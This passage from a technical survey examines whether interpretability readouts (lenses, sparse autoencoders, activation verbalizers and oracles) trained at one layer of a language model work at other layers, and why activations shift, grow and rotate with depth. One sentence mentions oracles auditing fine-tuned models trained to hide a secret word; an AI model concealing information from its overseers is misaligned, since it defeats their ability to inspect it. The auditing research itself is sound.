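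LatentLens does not use the unembedding. It stores the activations of words in nearly three million image captions at eight layers of the language model, then finds the stored activations closest to an image patch's activation. The closest ones often come from a different layer than the patch's. In most of the models, patches entering at layer 0 were most similar to text activations from around layers 8 to 16. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, the best matches came from layer 16, whichever layer the patch activation came from. So when the kind of input changes, the best layer to train a readout on may not be the layer where it is used.

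Image patches also change less than words as they pass through the model. Their cosine similarity with their own input vectors often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers, while for text it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. A frozen readout might therefore transfer between layers better on patches than on words, although Krojer and colleagues didn't test this.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced another vocabulary lens, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the tuned lens, it has one matrix per layer, but each matrix comes from the model's own computation instead of being fitted to the model's predictions.

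For a given prompt, one can calculate how a small change to the activation at layer l and token t would change the final activation at the same token or a later one, t′. The matrix of these effects is called the Jacobian. Averaging it over tokens and over 1,000 prompts gives

J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(l, t)

and the lens is

JacobianLens(h(l)) = softmax(LayerNorm(J(l)·h(l))·W_U)

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lens therefore ranks tokens by how strongly the activation tends to make the model produce them, now or later, across many contexts.

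The logit lens and the tuned lens can disagree about a middle layer. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of the country whose largest city is Istanbul, and at some layer it has computed "Turkey" but not yet "Ankara". In the tuned lens's training texts, activations that encode Turkey in this kind of question may usually lead to the prediction "Ankara". The tuned lens could learn that association and show "Ankara" before the model has computed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more aggressively than the logit lens does.

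This also complicates the comparison of logit and tuned lenses on text. The tuned lens's lower perplexity may come partly from computation that the translator does but the model hasn't done by that layer. A lower loss at a layer is therefore good evidence that the information needed for the prediction is available there, but weaker evidence that the model has already reached that prediction.

Correcting for each layer doesn't make all layers equally readable. The Jacobian lens's output is noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. Barez and colleagues report that in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most informative readouts come from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Later readouts mostly show the token the model is about to produce. For instance, when Gurnee and colleagues asked this model to count to five and introspect, words such as "halfway"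 and "done" appeared at middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained them. In the last few layers, the next token replaced these words.

The noise in the early layers could mean that they don't yet hold content in a form the model could output as words. It could also come from the lens itself, which ignores all nonlinear effects. This approximation is likely to be worst at early layers, where a single averaged matrix replaces most of the network.

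### Sparse autoencoders on other layers

A sparse autoencoder is harder to transfer than a lens in one respect, because it has to get two steps right. The version that Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, use computes

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc·(x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec·z + b

where x is the activation, TopK keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and each column of W_dec is that feature's direction. On another layer, the encoder might pick the wrong features, or it might pick the right ones but find that their directions no longer add up to the activation.

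Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on individual layers of three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and tested each one on the other layers. Each did best on its own layer. In the largest model, the reconstruction error changed sharply between the autoencoders trained on layers 4 and 5. The cause is unclear. Outlier dimensions appear in Pythia 12B at about the same layer, but that model is much larger, so this may be a coincidence.

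These tests leave out the last layer because its activations represent little besides the next-token prediction. They therefore don't measure transfer to the last layer, where one would expect transfer to be especially poor.

### One dictionary for all layers

In the same study's main experiment, Lawson and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on all layers at once. They treated the activations from each layer as separate training examples and standardised them to zero mean and unit variance, so that layers with large activations wouldn't dominate. By default, the autoencoder had 64 times as many features as each activation had dimensions (32,768 features for Pythia-70m), and 32 of them could be active at a time.

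In five Pythia models, a sparse autoencoder shared across layers had a reconstruction error between 0.081 and 0.106, comparable to autoencoders trained on a single layer. The error is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that always returns the average activation. The shared autoencoder's error was also more consistent across layers than that of any single-layer autoencoder.

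The reconstruction error was larger on newer models, at 0.210 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.299 for Llama 3.2 3B. But this error doesn't measure how much the reconstructions affect the model's predictions. Lawson and colleagues also replaced the activations with their reconstructions and measured the rise in next-token loss. Llama had the worst reconstructions, but its loss rose by only 0.347, less than any other model's. Gemma's rose by 1.483. A transfer test for autoencoders should therefore report both the reconstruction error and the rise in loss.

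A shared dictionary can be good even if layers don't share features, because some of its features could be used only for early layers and others only for late ones. Lawson and colleagues checked for one version of this, in which the dictionary holds near-copies of the same feature for different layers. They found few pairs of features with very similar directions. However, this check would miss copies of a feature whose direction rotates a lot between layers, because the copies' directions wouldn't be similar.

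### How long a feature stays active

Lawson and colleagues found that, for a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed from token to token. They had expected a feature that became active at one layer to stay active at later ones, because each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing what's there by default.

Researchers measured how widely a feature's activity on a token spreads across layers by turning that activity into a distribution over layers and taking its variance. If a feature has a strength of 3 at layer 4, 1 at layer 6 and 0 elsewhere, those two layers get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the variance is 0.75. A feature active at only one layer has a variance of zero.

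Pooled over 10 million tokens, the variance in a single feature's depth averaged 54% to 88% of the total variance over all features, depending on the model. So most features can occur over a wide range of depths, and the range was generally wider in larger models. But for a single token, a feature's variance in depth was only about 1% to 10% of its pooled variance.

In a 24-layer model with equal total activity at every layer, the total variance is about 48. If the two ratios are 70% and 5%, a feature's activity has a standard deviation of 5.8 layers over all tokens, but only 1.3 layers on any one token.

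The information may last longer than the layer or two in which a feature is active. The model may replace it with something more useful, or keep it and encode it in a different direction. A feature can also switch off even though its direction in the residual stream stays the same. Lawson and colleagues found that the average length of activations grows with depth. Suppose a feature contributes 3 units to an activation of length 10, and later layers add other content until the length is 30. After standardisation, the feature's share has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, and it may no longer be among the 32 strongest features.

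A linear probe has no such cutoff. It can add up many weak contributions, so its score may hardly change when individual features drop in or out of the top 32. This may be one reason why a probe's direction can stay stable across many more layers, as with the preference probes in Gemma-3-27B-IT, which transferred across more than half of the model. But nobody seems to have compared probes and autoencoder features for the same property in the same model, so the difference could also come from the models or the properties.

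### Adding tuned-lens maps

If features switch off because the coordinates change between layers, then translating all layers into the same coordinates should make them last longer. Lawson and colleagues tested this by passing each activation through a pre-trained tuned-lens translator before the autoencoder and reversing the translation afterwards. The results were mixed:

| Model | Unexplained variance | With tuned lens | Rise in model's loss | With tuned lens |
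|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.097 | 0.030 | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.432 | −0.080 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.414 | 0.827 |

The unexplained variance fell in all three models, but Lawson and colleagues computed it on the translated activations, so the two columns show errors for different vectors. The effect on the model's loss is easier to compare. For Pythia-410m, the loss rose about twice as much with the translators as without them. Pythia-160m did slightly better with the reconstructions than with its real activations, which is hard to explain.

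The translators didn't clearly make features stay active across more layers either. Pooled over tokens, a feature's share of the total variance fell to between 37% and 41%, so each feature covered a narrower range of layers. For single tokens, the spread rose relative to the pooled spread, partly because the pooled spread had shrunk. But the features also appeared to be active at somewhat more layers on an example prompt, so some of the increase is probably real.

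Adding the translators made autoencoders trained on one layer of Pythia-70m transfer worse to other layers. A translator is trained only on the final prediction, so it doesn't necessarily put the whole activation into the final layer's coordinates. Anything that doesn't affect the prediction can still be represented differently at each layer, and an autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole activation.

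### Reusing autoencoders and matching their features

Training an autoencoder for every layer takes a lot of compute, so researchers have a practical reason to reuse them. *Group-SAE* (2024), which proposes training autoencoders for groups of layers, cites work by Ghilardi and colleagues (2024) showing that autoencoders transfer both forward and backward between layers of one model. It also cites two studies in which autoencoder weights transferred between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma models. Belrose and colleagues similarly found that tuned lens translators from LLaMA 13B worked on Vicuna 13B, a fine-tuned version, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of extra divergence.

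Transferring an autoencoder to another layer can mean using it there unchanged or using its weights as the starting point for further training. Success in the second case shows only that the old weights are a better start than random ones. Researchers could distinguish the two by comparing a frozen autoencoder, a fine-tuned one and one trained from scratch on the same layer, and reporting how many training tokens each needed.

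Even if two layers each have a good autoencoder, it isn't obvious which features correspond. Feature 500 at layer 10 has no particular connection to feature 500 at layer 11, because training assigns the numbers arbitrarily. A simple way to match features is to pair each one with the feature at the other layer whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own.

However, the best match among thousands of candidates will look fairly good by chance. Lawson and colleagues' dictionary for Pythia-70m has 32,768 directions in 512 dimensions. If those directions were random, the closest match to a given direction would have a cosine of about 0.18. In the actual dictionary, the average feature had a cosine of 0.275 with its nearest neighbour. A cosine of 0.3 between features from two layers would therefore be poor evidence that they are the same feature, even though it would be high for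 a single random pair.

Another approach is to learn the connections. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains a network at each layer to predict the next layer's sparse features. It first trains all of these networks with a larger number of active features. It then fine-tunes them one at a time, starting at the output and working back towards the input, with fewer active features and with the later networks frozen. (A crosscoder avoids the matching problem in a different way, by learning one set of features for several layers together.)

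Learned connections show which features at one layer predict features at the next, while matching directions is used to look for the same feature at both layers. If a feature for "Paris" at one layer predicts a feature for "France" at the next, the connection is real and may help trace what the model computes. But the two features mean different things, so a readout that relied on the "Paris" feature would be wrong if it treated the "France" feature as its continuation. Researchers should also check that paired features are active on the same texts before concluding that a feature has carried over.

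## Can a model trained to describe one layer's activations describe another layer's?

A model trained to describe one layer's activations can, to some extent, describe another layer's. A verbalizer trained on layer 20 of a 28-layer model still produced text specific to the input when it received activations from layers 10 to 25, but not from the first two layers or the last one. This result comes from a single unreviewed forum post, and its scores depend on a second model that was also trained only for layer 20. Activation oracles trained at three depths also work at layers between those depths, but do much worse at very early ones.

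### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models: an activation verbalizer, which describes an activation in text, and a reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from that text. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the text must have carried much of what the activation encodes. Both models start as copies of the target model, whose activations they explain.

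In the design of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an activation h from layer l goes through four steps:

1. The researchers scale h to a fixed length.
2. They give the verbalizer a prompt that asks it to describe a vector, and put h in place of one token's embedding (the vector that normally represents a token before the first layer).
3. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
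4. The reconstructor, which stops after layer l, reads the description. A learned affine map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ of the original.

Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions more when they lead to a smaller error.

An untrained copy of the target model outputs nonsense at step 3, because it has never received a layer-l activation as a token embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise short texts, then fine-tune the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. During this warm start, every verbalizer has to learn to read a deep layer's vectors at its own input.

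The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation at that layer. This is 1 minus the unexplained variance used for sparse autoencoders in the previous section, so higher is better, and a negative FVE is worse than always returning the average. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the fully trained autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

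Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale activations to length 1 before measuring the error. If the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2c, where c is the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction. The denominator in FVE can't exceed 1, so FVE is at most 2c − 1, with c averaged over the examples. FVE therefore can't be positive when the average cosine is 0.5.

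The verbalizer was trained only on vectors from layer l, and the reconstructor produces vectors only for layer l. Training a pair for every layer would take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs.

kitft, in *NLA Models*, released pairs for one layer per model, including layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B and layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B. Both are about two-thirds of the way through. Other public verbalizers impose similar limits. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) compared its method with a verbalizer called Oracle Lens at the input to block 45 of Qwen3.6-27B, because that is where the public implementation reads.

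### A layer-20 verbalizer on all 28 layers

*Exploring generalization in NLAs*, a LessWrong post, tests how well a single verbalizer generalizes. Its author trained an autoencoder on layer-20 activations of Qwen2.5-7B, taken from 100,000 web documents. The warm-start descriptions came from the verbalizer kitft had already released for the same layer, so this replication isn't fully independent of the original work.

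The author then ran the verbalizer, without retraining it, on activations from all 28 layers for 2,000 texts from web pages, Wikipedia, PubMed, GitHub and Reddit. The reconstructor turned each description into a vector, which the author compared with the original activation using cosine similarity and recall@10. Recall@10 is the share of cases in which the right activation is among the reconstruction's top ten matches out of 500 activations from the same layer. Random guessing would give a recall@10 of 0.02.

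Kameshr, in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the model card for this verbalizer, gives the scores:

| Layers | Cosine similarity | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10–14 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.40–0.55 |
| 15–19 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.59–0.65 |
| 20 (training layer) | 0.692 | 0.682 |
| 21–25 | 0.56–0.67 | 0.42–0.67 |
| 27 | 0.215 | 0.005 |

The post compares these scores with two baselines. In the first, the verbalizer describes a vector of random noise, which shows what score the reconstructor gets from a description unrelated to any activation. The second shuffles the pairs, so that a description of one text's activation is scored against another text's activation from the same layer. The shuffled pairs still share whatever is typical of the layer, but not what is specific to the text.

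The shuffled baseline is the more important of the two because activations at the same layer are often similar. anicka's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av-v2*, another hobby replication at layer 20, reports an average cosine of 0.806 for correct descriptions and 0.711 for ones labelled "garbage". A cosine of 0.7 could therefore mean very little without a baseline.

At every layer, the layer-20 verbalizer did significantly better than the noise baseline. At layers 0, 1 and 27, it didn't beat the shuffled baseline, so there is no evidence that its descriptions of those layers had anything to do with the particular text. It did beat the shuffled baseline at layers 2 to 9, but with 2,000 texts even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the descriptions there may not have been useful.

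The post's claim that one model covers 15 layers with little loss of accuracy is too generous for the ends of the range, since recall@10 falls from 0.68 at layer 20 to about 0.40 at the worst of the layers from 10 to 14. The cosine scores look even worse. The post reports a positive FVE throughout layers 10 to 25, but if the author computed it on vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.52 implies an FVE of at most 0.04. The reconstruction would then be barely closer to the activation than the layer's average is.

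Even so, a recall of 0.40 is 20 times chance. If the descriptions conveyed only which of the five sources a text came from, and the sources were equally common, recall would be about 0.10. The verbalizer must therefore detect something more specific, perhaps the topic or the last few words, though it misses most of what varies between activations.

This verbalizer is also fairly weak on its own layer. By the same calculation, its cosine of 0.692 limits its FVE to about 0.38, roughly the level of a warm start. kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* reports an FVE of 0.752 for the original layer-20 pair, although on different texts. Further training might improve transfer by making the descriptions more accurate, or worsen it by fitting the verbalizer more closely to layer 20. Running the original pair on all 28 layers would help show which.

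### Rescaling the activations

Activation vectors tend to get longer with depth, so a vector from layer 10 may be shorter than any the verbalizer saw in training. To check whether this explains the decline, the author rescaled all activations to the median length at layer 20 and repeated the test, but the curves hardly changed.

This is good evidence that overall length isn't the main problem. The post also concludes that the layers are geometrically incompatible. But rescaling multiplies every coordinate by the same factor, so it can't correct a shift in the average activation or a few coordinates that grow much faster than the rest. Either could make the verbalizer fail even if the other coordinates kept their meaning. One could test for the first by subtracting each layer's average and adding layer 20's, and for the second by rescaling each coordinate separately.

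### Is the verbalizer failing, or the reconstructor?

The scores measure how well the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description, so they assess the descriptions only indirectly. The reconstructor learned to output layer-20 vectors, and the post doesn't describe refitting it for other layers.

Even if the verbalizer described a layer-5 activation perfectly, the reconstructor would still return something like the layer-20 activation for that text. If the true activations at layers 5 and 20 have a cosine of 0.3, the score would be about 0.3. The decline away from layer 20 could therefore partly reflect how different the layers' activations are, rather than how well the verbalizer describes them.

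The choice of reconstructor can have a large effect even at a single layer. anicka scored the same layer-20 descriptions with two reconstructors, both trained for layer 20. The average cosine was 0.806 with one and 0.468 with the other, a bigger gap than the one between layers 20 and 10 in the table. However, top-1 accuracy, which counts only exact matches, was similar, at 82% and 84%. Ranking measures such as recall@10 may therefore be less sensitive to the reconstructor than cosine is, at least when the reconstructor was trained for the right layer.

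At layer 15, the reconstructor ranks the right activation in the top ten more than half the time, which it couldn't do if the verbalizer's descriptions were completely wrong. So transfer between the middle layers is probably real, and it may be better than the scores suggest. The low scores at early layers and at layer 27 are harder to interpret, because either the verbalizer or the reconstructor could be causing them.

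One result in the post helps separate them. The author compared the reconstructions for the same text at different layers with one another, instead of with the true activations. The reconstructor can only produce layer-20 vectors, but that matters much less in this comparison because it applies to both reconstructions. Reconstructions from the middle layers were moderately similar to one another. Those from early layers had almost nothing in common with the rest, and the same was true of those from layer 27.

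The descriptions themselves must therefore change at the two ends of the model, so the reconstructor can't be the whole explanation. The changed descriptions may still be accurate. The last layer mostly encodes the next token, so an accurate description of it should differ from a description of layer 20. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that when they retrained an autoencoder at a later layer of the same model, its descriptions covered different things.

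Three further tests would help:

- Measure the cosine between each layer's true activations and those of layer 20 for the same texts. This gives a rough idea of the score that a perfect description would get from a layer-20 reconstructor.
- Compare each reconstruction with the text's true layer-20 activation. A close match would show that the verbalizer had read the other layer well enough to convey what layer 20 encodes.
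- Keep the verbalizer frozen and refit only the reconstructor on each layer. If the scores recover, the descriptions already contained the information.

It would also help to know how well verbalizers describe the layers they were trained on. *nla-qwen2.5-7b-universal-av*, by anicka, provides some of this information for a single verbalizer trained on all 28 layers of the same model. From its descriptions, a matching reconstructor reaches a cosine of 0.615 at layer 20, 0.380 at layer 10 and 0.435 at layer 27, after subtracting each layer's average. These values aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but they suggest that text can convey a good deal about layer 27 when the autoencoder has trained on it, and that layer 10 is harder to describe even then. So some of the layer-20 verbalizer's decline at layer 10 may not be due to transfer.

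The post recommends training a few verbalizers at different depths instead of one for every layer. That seems reasonable for getting the gist of a text from middle-layer activations. It's much less well supported for an audit that depends on details, because nobody has compared the descriptions from a layer's own verbalizer with those from a verbalizer trained on another layer.

### Why the injection scale matters

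Although rescaling made little difference in that test, the length of the inserted vector matters a lot when training a verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to the same length, α, which is much larger than the length of a typical token embedding. They suggest that a large α lets the vector pass through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers whose weights can already read it, but they haven't studied this carefully.

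This explanation fits how transformers work. Each layer normalises its input before computing an update, so the update doesn't get much bigger when the input vector does. Suppose the early layers together add a vector of length 10, at right angles to the inserted one. The sum then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the inserted vector if that vector also has length 10, and 0.995 if it has length 100.

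To choose α, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalizers at several scales, once with the correct descriptions and once with randomly reassigned ones. They picked the scale with the largest gap in final loss between the two, since a larger gap means the verbalizer is getting more information from the vector. From these sweeps they derived a simple rule:

α ≈ the 75th percentile of ‖h‖ at the training layer

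In other words, if three-quarters of the layer's activations are shorter than 120, α should be about 120.

Rescaling hardly affected the layer-20 replication, even though a verbalizer can be sensitive to α. One possible reason is that the two tests differ. The sweeps trained a new verbalizer at each scale, while the replication changed the activation's length only when testing a trained one. Kameshr's sample code also inserts the activation at its original length. At layer 20, this is close to the length given by the rule, and activations from the other middle layers may also have been long enough to pass through the early layers.

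Because the 75th percentile differs between layers, anyone who moves a verbalizer to another layer has to choose between keeping the α from training and recomputing it. Keeping it seems the safer default, since the verbalizer was trained on vectors of that length. Recomputing it would change the length of the input vectors as well as the layer they come from, which would make a failure harder to explain.

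The scale is also easy to apply incorrectly. Every vector given to anicka's verbalizer should have length 150. The model card includes a warning against multiplying by 150 instead, which would give an activation of length 80 a length of 12,000.

In informal tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got slightly better results by replacing the fixed constant with a learned affine map, which they weakly recommend. Such a map could also correct for shifts and uneven scales. But it would be fitted to the training layer's activations, so without refitting it might make the verbalizer transfer worse to other layers.

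### How activation oracles handle depth

Unlike these verbalizers, most activation oracles are trained on several layers from the start. Karvonen and colleagues took their training activations equally from layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model. The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, followed by one placeholder token for each activation and a question. The oracle can therefore learn to read different layers differently.

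The activations all enter the oracle at its layer 1, whichever layer they come from. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the activation to be explained, the oracle continues with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This is called norm-matched injection, because the added vector always has the same length as h. Multiplying v by 2 or by 100 doesn't change h′, so the oracle receives only the direction of v, and growth in the length of activations with depth can't affect it.

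Earlier work replaced h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing h, activation lengths grew 20-fold during training when they injected at layer 0 and 100,000-fold when they injected at layer 1. Adding a norm-matched vector fixed the problem. This success also shows that a decoder can work without a very large injected vector. If v is at right angles to h, each contributes half of the squared length of h′, whereas the verbalizers' α makes the inserted activation dominate.

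Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on yes-or-no classification tasks at layers they hadn't trained on. The oracles performed well at 33% and 66% of depth, about as well as at the three training depths, but much worse at 0% and 10%. The likely reasons they give are that early layers contain less of the information the tasks require and that those layers are unlike any the oracle trained on. Fitting a new oracle, or even a linear probe, at 10% of depth would help distinguish between these explanations.

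Both successful layers lie between training depths, and both failures lie outside them. This fits the idea that an oracle can interpolate between layers but not extrapolate. However, the test included no layers beyond 75% of depth, so it doesn't show how an oracle would do near the end of the model, where the layer-20 verbalizer failed.

Training on a layer doesn't guarantee good results either. The oracle was trained on activations from both 50% and 75% of the model's depth, but it did worse with those from 75% when it had to uncover something a fine-tuned model was hiding, such as a secret word. It showed no such drop on the classification tasks. A layer that works well for simple questions may therefore be a poor choice for an audit.

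None of these experiments trains an oracle on one layer and tests it unchanged on others, which would be the closest equivalent to the layer-20 test. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained on only one middle layer, but Karvonen and colleagues report no results for it at other depths. They also don't test what happens when the prompt gives the wrong layer number, so it's unclear whether the oracle identifies the layer from that number or from the activation itself.

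An oracle's failure at an unfamiliar layer can also be hard to notice, because it still answers in fluent sentences, whereas a probe applied to the wrong layer may give every example nearly the same score. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train their oracles to express uncertainty and found that the oracles often guess. Anthropic adds that an oracle may infer things from an activation that the target model hasn't inferred. Before relying on an oracle at a new layer, researchers should therefore test it there on questions with known answers, including some that nobody could guess from the topic of the text.

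## What changes between layers that breaks a fixed readout?

Four changes between layers can break a fixed readout that is trained at one layer and tested at another. The average activation can shift, activations can get longer, a few coordinates can become far larger than the rest, and the direction that encodes a property can rotate. Researchers have measured all four in language models. A shift or a uniform change in length is easy to correct, but correcting a rotation requires a learned map or a new probe.

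Take a linear probe trained at layer l and applied unchanged at a later layer m. Adding up the updates in between gives

w·h(m) + b = [w·h(l) + b] + w·[F(h(l)) + F(h(l+1)) + … + F(h(m−1))]

This equation is exact for every example. We can use a simple model of the activations to show how the probe's accuracy at layer m depends on the variation in the last term between examples.

Suppose the two classes form Gaussian clouds with the same covariance S, and their means differ by a vector D. The probe's scores for the two classes then have means w·D apart, and each class has a standard deviation of √(wᵀSw). If the threshold is halfway between the means and the classes are equally common, then

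accuracy = Φ( w·D / (2√(wᵀSw)) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Under the same assumptions, AUROC is Φ(w·D / √(2wᵀSw)).

### A worked example

Let activations have just two coordinates. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on each axis, and the probe is w = (1, 0) with a threshold of 0. Then w·D = 2 and the accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%. The table shows what happens to this frozen probe, or a slight variant of it, when the test layer differs in one respect:

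| Change at the test layer | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| Both means shift by (3, 0) | 50% | 0.998 |
| The class difference rotates by 60° | 84% | 0.92 |
| The class difference rotates by 90° | 50% | 0.50 |
| Noise on the second axis grows from 0.5 to 20, with w = (1, 0.1) | 69% | 0.75 |
| Everything triples in size, with means at 1 and 3 and a threshold of 2 | 63% | 0.998 |

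A refitted probe would reach 97.7% in every row, so no information is missing in any of them.

After the shift, the means are at 4 and 2, so nearly every example scores above 0 and gets the same label. When every score triples, the means move to 3 and 9 while the threshold stays at 2, so about three-quarters of the lower class is misclassified. AUROC doesn't change in either case because the examples keep their order.

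The rotation and the extra noise do change the order. With w = (1, 0.1), the small weight on the second axis is harmless at the training layer, where accuracy is still 97.7%. Once the noise on that axis grows 40-fold, the second axis adds more noise to the score than the first. A rotation scales w·D by the cosine of the angle. Beyond 90° the cosine is negative, so the probe does worse than guessing, with 16% accuracy at 120°.

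### Shifts in the average activation

Layer updates in real models don't average to zero, so the tuned lens includes a learned constant. Belrose and colleagues suggest that a network may learn to rely on the average of its later layers' updates as a bias term.

A shift affects a linear probe only through its component along the probe's weight vector w. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, a random shift would typically have a component along w of about 1/64 of its length. If the shift has a length of 200, that component is about 3, which can still be enough to break the probe because the gap between the classes may be smaller than that.

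The usual symptom is a probe that gives almost every example the same label, as the Greek word-order probe did at early layers.

### Activations get longer with depth

The residual stream tends to get longer with depth because each layer adds a vector to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that if L layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the total is L, so its length is about √L. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that the length can grow faster, in proportion to the number of layers, early in training, when the updates point in roughly the same direction as the original embedding. In that case, 36 updates of length 1 would add up to a length of about 36, compared with about 6 if they were independent.

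Later layers may also write larger updates. To overwrite what is in the residual stream, a layer has to produce a vector with about the same norm as the stream, so as the stream grows, the updates can grow too and enlarge it further.

Measured growth varies a lot between models:

- *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) finds that the length of the residual stream grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed.
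- In Qwen3 models, according to *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), the length stays fairly stable for the first three-quarters of the layers and rises sharply in the last quarter.
- *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a jump from about 75 to about 188 between layers 22 and 24 of a model with 2 billion parameters.

A moderate average growth rate can therefore hide an abrupt change between two nearby layers. In the tripling example, a probe would do well up to the jump and then fail, even if the property's direction stayed the same.

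The model itself copes with this growth because its layers normalise their input, but a probe on raw activations has no such protection.

Dividing each activation by its own length before probing removes differences in length between tokens as well as between layers. If length helps to predict the property, a probe trained on these normalised activations can't use that information. Dividing every activation in a layer by the same factor avoids this problem because it preserves the relative lengths of different tokens' activations.

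Steering has the same problem with absolute units. In *Look Before You Steer*, the jump in length meant a fixed set of steering coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24 as at layer 22. The model's outputs lost coherence, and very few features at that layer could still be used for steering.

### A few coordinates become very large

Coordinates grow by different amounts, which makes growth more than a minor problem. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a pattern found in every model examined so far, in which a handful of coordinates reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. These values, known as massive activations, occur mostly at a single token position and barely change from one input to another.

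In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how massive activations appear and disappear. One or two early blocks write them into the residual stream. The middle blocks leave them almost unchanged, because the values these blocks add to the same coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks cancel the massive activations by adding equally large values with the opposite sign.

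The large values come mainly from feed-forward blocks that, for certain inputs, behave roughly like

output in coordinate k ≈ λ·(s·h)²

where h is the normalised input, s is a particular direction and λ is very large. An input that points along s produces a huge output, and other inputs produce little. All the affected coordinates have nearly the same s, so they become large together.

In Qwen3 8B, the feed-forward block of layer 7 writes the large values, and layers 35 and 36, the last two, remove them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they originate at layer 7 of that model. In Llama 2 7B, they arise at layer 2 and disappear at layer 31 of 32. So these models have one boundary near the start and another near the end, and the largest coordinates hardly change between them. This fits the many results in which transfer is good in the middle of a model and poor at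 its ends. These boundaries can't explain a break halfway through, such as the one between the early and late preference probes in Gemma-3-27B-IT, unless that model behaves differently.

Massive activations affect a probe only if it reads the tokens where they occur. A probe on the last token of a long prompt would usually miss them, while one on the first token would read almost the same large values for every prompt, which amounts to a shift in the average activation.

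Averaging over all tokens can be worse, because it can make a probe's score depend on prompt length. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 at the first token and near 0 elsewhere. Its average is about 100 in a prompt of 10 tokens and 25 in a prompt of 40. A probe with a weight of 0.1 on that coordinate adds about 10 to the short prompt's score and 2.5 to the long one's. If the classes' scores differ by only 2, this 7.5-point gap makes the probe sort prompts mostly by length. At a layer before the large values appear, the same weight would have almost no effect.

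The size of the outliers differs greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but in Llama-3-8B the maximum was only 30 to 40, reached in the final layers. In models with very large values at the middle layers, one or two directions explained 50–90% of the variance there, while in models with gradual growth it took hundreds of directions at every depth. Sun and colleagues list Llama 3 8B among the models with massive activations, so the low maximum may reflect which tokens *Model Internal Sleuthing* sampled.

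Outlier dimensions also affect how layers read the stream. After normalising its input, each layer multiplies every coordinate by a learned weight. *LayerRoPE* (2026) finds that the vector of these weights changes in size and direction with depth. About 99% of the weights follow a common path, and a few outlier dimensions cause the change in direction. The layers therefore adjust at least partly to uneven growth in the stream, while a frozen probe keeps the weights it learned at one depth.

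Large models do not always develop outlier activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that was trained on a trillion tokens without developing the usual outliers. Its developers had replaced the standard Adam optimiser. Comparing such a model with an ordinary one would be a good test of how much outliers affect probe transfer between layers.

### The direction of a concept rotates

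Adding to a vector can rotate the direction of a concept, even though everything earlier layers added is still in the sum, because each layer's update depends on its input. Suppose a layer adds 0.1 units along the second axis for every unit its input has along the first, and subtracts 0.1 units along the first axis for every unit its input has along the second. An activation of (1, 0) becomes (1, 0.1), a rotation of 5.7°. Ten such layers rotate the activation by 57° but lengthen it by only about 5%.

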